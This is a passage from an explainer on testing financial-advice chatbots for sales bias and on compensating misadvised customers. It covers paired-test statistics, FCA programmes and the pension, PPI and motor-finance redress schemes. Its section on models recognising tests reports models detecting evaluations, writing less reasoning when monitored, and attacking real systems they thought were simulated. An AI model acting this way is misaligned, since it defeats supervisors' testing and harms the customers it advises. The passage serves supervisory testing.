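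To choose the number of conversations, the tester first decides how small a difference matters. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, and p̄ is their average, each arm of the test needs

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at the usual 5%, so an unbiased chatbot would fail one test in 20 by chance. The 0.842 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. For rates of 5% and 10%, the formula gives (0.730 + 0.312)² / 0.0025, or about 435 conversations in each arm.

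Large biases are much easier to find than small ones. Telling a 5% rate from a 20% rate takes only 76 conversations in each group, but telling 5% from 6% takes about 8,200. A supervisor should not expect a quick test to rule out a small bias, which could still affect many people if the chatbot has millions of users.

The maker of the sales agent Javo reported a cost of six cents a conversation. At that rate, all 870 conversations would cost about $52. The result applies only to this customer, so the tester would want to try others, and testing 20 customers would cost only about $1,000. With that many tests, even an unbiased chatbot would probably fail at least one by chance. The tester could count a failure only if a second test confirmed it. That would cut false alarms to about one in 400, but would also reduce the chance of catching a five-point bias from 80% to 64%.

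A supervisor can present the same customer to a chatbot hundreds of times in an afternoon, each time using a copy with no memory of the earlier conversations. This test would not have worked on a pension salesman, who would have recognised the customer on her second visit and known if his commission had changed. Researchers in India and Boston instead sent similar customers to many advisers, but that measures the average adviser, and the advisers' pay stayed the same.

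### What swapping the payments misses

Swapping the payments tests the chatbot only if it has some information about who pays. If the provider leaves payments out of the prompt and the product data, the swap won't change the chatbot's advice, even if earlier training taught it to favour the managed fund. To look for a learned preference, a supervisor can swap the names of the managed fund and the tracker. A chatbot that keeps recommending the same name, even though the fund now under that name charges more, is not comparing the funds properly. The supervisor can also give the same cases to the model as it was before the provider fine-tuned it, if the supplier still has that version.

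The paired test can miss a bigger problem, which is that the product list may leave out the customer's best option. Suppose the provider has loaded only its own two funds, and the chatbot recommends the managed fund 5% of the time whichever fund pays more. The chatbot passes the paired test, but most of its recommendations are wrong if the customer's best option is to leave her money in her old scheme. The tester therefore needs cases in which qualified advisers agree that the customer should buy nothing or go elsewhere, and should count how often the chatbot gives that advice.

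Most supervisors can't closely read 870 long conversations, but automated judges also make mistakes. In the sponsorship replication, AI judges disagreed widely about the same replies. Even errors that are equally common in both arms make a difference harder to detect. If the judge misreads one recommendation in 20, true rates of 5% and 10% show up as 9.5% and 14%, and the tester needs about 800 conversations in each arm instead of 435. Errors that are more common in one arm are worse, because they can create a false difference or hide a real one. To measure how often the judge is wrong, people should read a random sample from each arm without knowing which arm each conversation came from.

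### When the model recognises the test

A chatbot may also behave better because it is being tested, as sellers did when their managers were watching. The UK government's AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

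In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's work. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning when told they were being monitored.

A model can notice a test without changing its answer, and evidence on whether noticing changes the answer is thinner. In 43% of Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, an AI judge linked the model's internal awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. The blogger cheema (2026), who highlights these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this changed the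 model's behaviour.

A chatbot may behave differently when it detects a test. Both arms of a paired test look equally artificial, so this shouldn't create a false difference between them, but it could hide a real one. Suppose the chatbot favours the better-paying fund by five percentage points, but only in conversations it doesn't treat as tests, and it treats 90% of the tester's conversations as tests. The measured gap would shrink to half a percentage point, and the tester would need more than 31,000 conversations in each arm to find it reliably.

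A pass is less informative than a failure, because a model that can both deceive and recognise an evaluation may appear harmless in testing and behave differently in use (Apollo Research, 2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which a model attacked real people's systems while reasoning that they were part of a simulation. It recommends treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought the situation was simulated. By the same reasoning, a provider could not dismiss a failed paired test on the grounds that the chatbot had guessed it was talking to a tester.

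None of these findings comes from financial advice, and a model may be much less likely to recognise an ordinary pension question as a test than an exercise to see whether it will break out of a secure system. A supervisor can reduce the risk of recognition by sending anonymised questions from real customers, with their spelling mistakes and missing details, through the live service. It should also compare the results with the conversation logs. If the chatbot recommends the managed fund to 5% of test customers but 15% of similar real ones, the supervisor should trust the logs.

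### What supervisors do now

The FCA's most practical work so far is AI Live Testing, in which firms test AI systems with help from the regulator and its technical partner, Advai. The first group of seven firms included NatWest, Monzo, Santander and the pension provider Scottish Widows, and the FCA said some of the uses under test involved financial advice. In spring 2026, the FCA (2026) named a second group of eight, including Barclays, Experian, UBS and Scottish Widows again. Their projects include AI support for people making investments. Testing is due to finish by the end of 2026, and an evaluation report should follow in the first quarter of 2027.

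Checks for sales bias would fit within the programme, which covers how firms evaluate, monitor and govern their systems. But firms apply to take part and receive support, so it resembles coaching more than mystery shopping. A firm that had chosen its chatbot for its high sales conversion rate would have little reason to apply.

The FCA has also begun to publish what it has learned from its supervision, contact with firms and testing programmes. Its *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice. A summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), lists the three main subjects as the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The lawyers expect closer scrutiny and advise firms to have evidence ready. In November the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026)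 set out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

Mills recommends going further with an "Agentic Supervisory Model", in which the FCA would use its own AI tools to spot patterns across firms that no single firm can see. For example, it could test every pension chatbot on the market each month with the same 500 customer cases. If six providers' chatbots all began recommending more transfers in the same week, the cause would more likely be a shared model than six separate decisions about sales. The proposal would give human supervisors better tools, and the FCA's board and executives would decide whether to build them.

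The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, told investment firms in May 2024 that their existing duties, including acting in the client's best interest, still apply when they use AI. In July 2023, the American SEC had proposed a more specific rule that would have required brokers and investment advisers to test for conflicts of interest in technology that predicts or guides investors' behaviour. They would have had to test it before first using it, before any material change to it and periodically afterwards, and to eliminate or neutralise any conflict that put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

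## Who would be responsible for compensating customers of an AI adviser?

By the time a supervisor proves that a chatbot's advice was biased, thousands of customers may have followed it. After the pension and payment protection insurance (PPI) scandals, British firms paid their customers about £50 billion because the law held each firm responsible for what its sellers had said. Some chatbots may have no firm that is legally responsible for their advice.

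### Pensions: finding the customers

In October 1994 the Securities and Investments Board ordered firms to review their own pension sales since April 1988 and contact the customers, whether or not they had complained. For each sale, the firm had to ask whether the seller had broken the rules, whether this had led the customer to give up a workplace pension, and how much worse off the customer was.

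To measure the loss, a firm compared the personal pension with what the employer's scheme would have provided:

loss = cost today of the missing scheme benefits − value of the personal pension

The woman of 35 on £15,000 opted out of her employer's scheme. If the firm reviews her case after seven years, she has missed out on a pension of seven-sixtieths of her salary, or £1,750 a year from the age of 60. That income would cost £35,000 when she retires, or about £17,300 at the time of the review if money grows at 4% a year until then. Her personal pension is worth about £6,500, so she has lost about £10,800.

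Her compensation depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. At 6%, the missing benefits would cost only £12,300 today, and her compensation would fall to £5,800. Firms stood to gain from optimistic assumptions, so the regulators set them. If the employer's scheme would take a customer back, the firm paid the scheme to restore the missing years. Otherwise the firm usually topped up the personal pension.

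Firms started slowly, partly because they needed salary and service records from thousands of employers' schemes. In 1997 the Treasury minister Helen Liddell began publicly naming the slowest. Firms did not start reviewing younger customers' cases until 1999. The review closed in 2002, having produced £11.8 billion in compensation. An industry-funded scheme handled claims against advisers who had gone out of business.

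### PPI: waiting for complaints

PPI customers mostly had to come forward themselves. In August 2010 the FSA issued rules, effective that December, on how firms must judge their complaints. If a seller had hidden the price or failed to make clear that the cover was optional, for example, the firm normally had to presume that the customer would not have bought it if properly informed. The FSA also told firms to look for recurring faults and consider contacting customers who had not complained.

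The banks' trade association challenged the rules in the High Court. It argued that the FSA was judging old sales by broad principles instead of the detailed rules that had applied at the time. The court rejected the challenge in April 2011, and the large payments began.

A customer who was mis-sold a policy normally got back the premiums and the loan interest on them, plus simple interest at 8% a year. The borrower who paid £3,650 over five years for a £3,000 policy would have received about £4,370 if the lender had settled at the end of the loan.

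In November 2014 the Supreme Court added another ground for compensation in *Plevin v Paragon Personal Finance*. Susan Plevin had borrowed £34,000 and paid £5,780 for PPI. The lender and broker kept 71.8% of the premium as commission without telling her the amount. The court held that hiding such a large commission made her relationship with the lender unfair under consumer credit law.

The FCA turned the judgment into rules in 2017. Firms should normally treat the relationship as unfair if hidden commission exceeded half of the premium, and repay the excess with interest. The excess on a policy like Plevin's is about £1,260, much less than a full refund, but the customer doesn't have to show that anyone advised her badly.

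The FCA set and advertised a final deadline of 29 August 2019 for complaints about payment protection insurance. Firms received a last rush of claims before then, and payments since January 2011 eventually reached £38.3 billion. Relying on complaints meant that many customers kept less of their compensation, because they hired claims management companies. The National Audit Office estimated that these companies took up to £5 billion of the first £22.2 billion paid.

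### Motor finance: paying for hidden commission

Until January 2021, many lenders let car dealers choose a buyer's interest rate and paid the dealer more commission for a higher one. Few buyers knew that the dealer could choose the rate. Raising it from 5% to 8% on a four-year loan of £10,000 costs the buyer about £660 in extra interest.

In August 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that the car dealers in three test cases owed their customers no duty of loyalty, because a dealer selling a car is plainly looking after its own interests. But it upheld one buyer's claim that his relationship with the lender was unfair. The hidden commission equalled a quarter of the sum he had borrowed, and the paperwork had concealed the dealer's ties to the lender.

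The FCA proposed an industry-wide scheme that October and confirmed it in March 2026. The scheme covers agreements made between April 2007 and November 2024, and the FCA expected lenders to pay about £7.5 billion, or about £830 per agreement. As of late 2026, the final bill is unknown because it depends on how many people take part and on any legal challenges.

Lenders must pay even though dealers chose the interest rates. While it investigated, the FCA ordered lenders to preserve their records. It also proposed that a lender without evidence of disclosure should assume there had been none. A similar presumption for AI advisers would give firms a strong reason to keep their logs.

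### What redress needs

These programmes needed an authorised firm that had to pay, evidence of what happened in the sale, and a standard to judge it by. Customers also needed somewhere to go if the firm refused to pay or had failed. In the UK, the Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes free for the customer, and the Financial Services Compensation Scheme generally pays up to £85,000 for bad pension or investment advice from a failed firm.

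The pension provider's own chatbot and a general chatbot such as ChatGPT offer very different protection:

| What redress needs | Provider's chatbot | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| An authorised firm | The provider | None, in the FCA's view |
| Evidence of the sale | Logs that the provider controls | Perhaps only the user's chat history |
| A standard for the advice | Suitability rules for personal recommendations, and the Consumer Duty | General contract, negligence and consumer law |
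| An ombudsman | Financial Ombudsman Service | None for financial advice |
| A compensation fund | Available if the provider fails | None |

### When the chatbot belongs to a regulated firm

The provider could not escape responsibility by blaming its chatbot. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay. The ruling does not bind British courts, but British regulators take the same position. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the FCA holds firms responsible for AI services that third parties supply. Financial Institutions News reports that four UK regulators agree that existing rules cover AI agents.

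If the chatbot gave our 52-year-old unsuitable advice to give up her guaranteed pension, she could therefore complain to the provider and then to the ombudsman. She could also sue for breach of the suitability rules, although the Consumer Duty by itself gives customers no right to sue. She would not have to prove that the provider had trained the chatbot on sales. The provider might recover some of the money from its AI supplier, depending on their contract, but she would not have to wait for that.

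A named executive could also face a penalty. Under the Senior Managers Regime, the FCA can act against the manager responsible for part of a business if that part breaks the rules and the manager did not take "reasonable steps" to prevent it. In the ten-prompt example, a manager who approved version 9 after seeing only its conversion rate would have a poor defence, while one who had asked for suitability results and received misleading figures would have a better one.

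*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) warns that reasonable steps will become harder to demonstrate as AI systems act more independently and suppliers change their models. No firm that responded to the review wanted a different accountability regime, but many were unsure how to comply with the current one. In January, Parliament's Treasury Committee had asked the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how much senior managers should be expected to understand about AI, according to BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say*. The FCA's October guidance gives examples of how firms assign responsibility but introduces no new requirements.

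Penalising a manager does not compensate the customer, but it may help the customer indirectly, because a manager who expects to be held responsible for the advice has a reason to keep the evidence.

### Why keep an old chatbot?

A transcript is enough to settle many complaints. If it shows that the customer mentioned a guaranteed pension and the chatbot told her to transfer without asking anything else, the ombudsman has most of the evidence it needs.

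Investigators cannot tell from the transcript whether the chatbot gave the same advice to everyone like her, or whether payments to the provider influenced that advice. To find out, they need to rerun the old version, including in paired tests. They would need the model, system prompt, product data and settings from that day, and any software that supplied extra information. If the supplier has retired the model, they can learn little about what customers were told by testing its replacement.

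The provider may need this evidence for a long time. A customer can generally complain to the ombudsman within six years of the advice or, if later, within three years of the date she should have realised she had cause to complain. With a pension, the second limit may expire decades after the conversation. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed an overall ten-year limit, which could shut out people who discover the problem only at retirement unless the rules make an exception for them.

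FCA rules already require firms to keep suitability records for pension transfers indefinitely, but those rules describe the records of an advised sale and do not clearly cover the weights of a model that someone else owns. A provider could require its supplier to keep old versions, or deposit copies with a third party. Transcripts cost almost nothing to store, but a supplier may object to copies of a valuable model being held outside its control. Customers may also object to a firm keeping intimate conversations about money for 30 years, so access would need strict limits.

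Good logs could make a past business review much faster than the one for pensions. Software could find every conversation in which the chatbot recommended a transfer without asking about guarantees, and staff could check those cases and calculate losses. The provider could identify affected customers before they complained. EconoTimes reports that the FCA wants major incident reporting to cover significant AI failures and near misses, which would give the regulator an early warning.

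Compensating the customers might be harder than finding them. If one faulty version misadvised 5,000 people and each lost £10,800, the bill would be £54 million, enough to ruin a small firm. If the firm failed, the compensation scheme would pay the customers and recover the cost through a levy on other financial firms. If many advisers had relied on the same faulty model, they could fail at the same time, and the remaining firms would face a much larger levy.

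### When the customer asks a general chatbot

Suppose our 52-year-old asks ChatGPT whether to move her £40,000 into a managed fund, follows the answer and loses money. The ombudsman covers authorised firms, and the compensation scheme pays for their failures. OpenAI is not authorised to give financial advice in the UK, so she can use neither.

The company that sold her the fund is authorised and owes her the Consumer Duty, for instance on charges and clear information. But it can reply that it gave her no advice, and it is not responsible for a recommendation she received elsewhere. The user of a general chatbot can therefore buy a regulated product when no regulated firm is responsible for whether it suits her. If her guaranteed pension is worth more than £30,000, however, she must still consult a regulated adviser before transferring it, as the steelworkers had to.

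A customer could sue the AI company. British consumer law requires the provider of a paid service to use reasonable care and skill, and a company cannot simply exclude that duty in its terms. But the customer would have to show what standard applies to a general chatbot, prove that its answer caused her loss, and risk legal costs that could exceed the loss.

A disclaimer could weaken her case. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), the leading English case on careless advice, the claimant lost because the bank had given its opinion "without responsibility". Courts can now reject unfair disclaimers to consumers, but a clear warning not to rely on a chatbot for financial advice would still help the company argue that it had accepted no responsibility for the answer.

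### Should general chatbots come inside the perimeter?

In January, the UK Treasury Committee accused regulators, including the FCA, of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI and listed unregulated financial advice from ChatGPT among the possible harms, according to SCL's *Treasury Committee says AI in financial services risk harms* (2026).

On 6 July 2026, Mills recommended that the FCA consider a review of general-purpose models within three to six months. The review would examine how people use these models for savings, pensions, mortgages and debt, and how existing law applies. The FCA could then amend its guidance, ask the government to change the regulatory perimeter, or leave the perimeter unchanged.

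Mills's main reasons are that many users don't know they may have no route to redress, and that referral fees and paid placement could spread before any regulator oversees them. Jonathan Herbst of the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright told Reuters that Mills was asking whether the rules needed to evolve, not proposing an immediate crackdown. The FCA does not have to follow the recommendations (Insurance Journal, 2026).

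Peers discussed the question at a House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee hearing on 2 September. One had found AI helpful for understanding insurance and pointed out that ChatGPT was doing some of the work of price comparison websites, which the FCA regulates. David Geale, an executive director of the FCA, replied that those websites earn money from customers' transactions, whereas people could not yet complete a purchase through AI. He added that Parliament decides which activities the FCA regulates, and that the FCA can impose requirements only on regulated firms (Insurance Post's *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT*).

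Geale's distinction is reasonable but may not last. ChatGPT already carries adverts and connects to financial firms' services. An advert that pays per click gives the operator an interest in what the user does next, even though it differs from commission on a completed sale. Geale accepted that agents that can carry out transactions would raise the question again.

The FCA set out its answer on 19 October in a speech by Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer (Rusu, 2026). She asked AI companies for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on financial information and advice, but set no deadline. Grice (2026) quotes her as saying that AI can widen access to financial tools while blurring the boundary of regulation. The FCA's response was to make the existing boundary clear, "not simply to expand our remit", according to Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026).

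Three days later Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said that the regulator would not advocate new legislation on AI (Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, 2026). The FCA argues more generally that flexible rules based on outcomes suit a fast-moving technology and support growth. This argument is stronger for regulated firms, which already have to produce good outcomes, than for AI companies that have no such duty. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, had signalled in the summer that AI agents might need their own rules, but she was concerned about the stability of the financial system.

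There is also a practical case for restraint. If AI companies needed authorisation for anything resembling advice, some would probably block questions about money. People who can't afford an adviser would then lose a free source of help that is often sound.

Some critics think the FCA already has the power it needs. The solicitor Gareth Fatchett asked several widely available models for specific financial advice. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (Fatchett, 2026), he disputes the FCA's position that people using these models are not receiving regulated advice, though he accepts that there are "genuine legal complications".

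The wording of the law gives this view some support. For a company without authorisation, regulated advice can include an opinion on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment, even one not tailored to the customer. A chatbot that tells someone to buy a named fund seems to give such an opinion. The main difficulty is that the company must also be in the business of giving such advice. An AI company can say that it sells a general tool, and that the user chose to ask about pensions.

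If the critics are right, customers could have a remedy against the firm that sold the product. In 2021 the Court of Appeal let Russell Adams undo a pension contract with a regulated provider because an unauthorised firm had advised him to take it out. Our customer might use the same rule against the company that sold her the managed fund. But a court can let a contract stand if that is fair, and it would consider whether the company knew about the unauthorised advice. She still couldn't take a complaint about the chatbot to the ombudsman.

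Parliament and the Treasury could choose a middle option between full authorisation and disclaimers. Mills points to the Designated Activities Regime, which lets the Treasury bring a specific activity within the FCA's rules without requiring every company that does it to be authorised. The Treasury could, for example, use it to cover chatbots that earn money when users buy financial products. This would target the conflict of interest that caused trouble in the scandals involving human advisers, and leave alone general answers that the company is not paid for. Designation does not automatically provide an ombudsman or a source of funds, so the new rules would have to include both for customers to get their money back.

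O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations*, reports that the FCA warned firms to communicate transparently in its November statement on AI agents. The statement does not give users of general chatbots a right to compensation.

### The United States and the European Union

American customers have weaker routes to compensation, even against human advisers. The United States has no national financial ombudsman, and most disputes with brokers go to arbitration run by the industry's own regulator. The fund that protects customers of failed brokers replaces missing cash and securities but does not cover losses from bad advice.

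American law requires many people paid for advice on securities to register, but exempts publishers of impersonal advice, such as newsletters. A chatbot that answers one user's questions about her own savings fits that exemption poorly. Registration would impose a fiduciary duty but would not create a fund to compensate her.

The EU requires firms that make personal investment recommendations to be authorised. The minimum compensation it requires, €20,000, mainly covers money and investments that a failed firm cannot return. The AI Act allows regulators to fine AI companies, but the fines do not go to customers. A new product liability law applies to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so someone who lost only pension income would have to rely on national law. The European Commission proposed a directive to make it easier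 to sue over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025.
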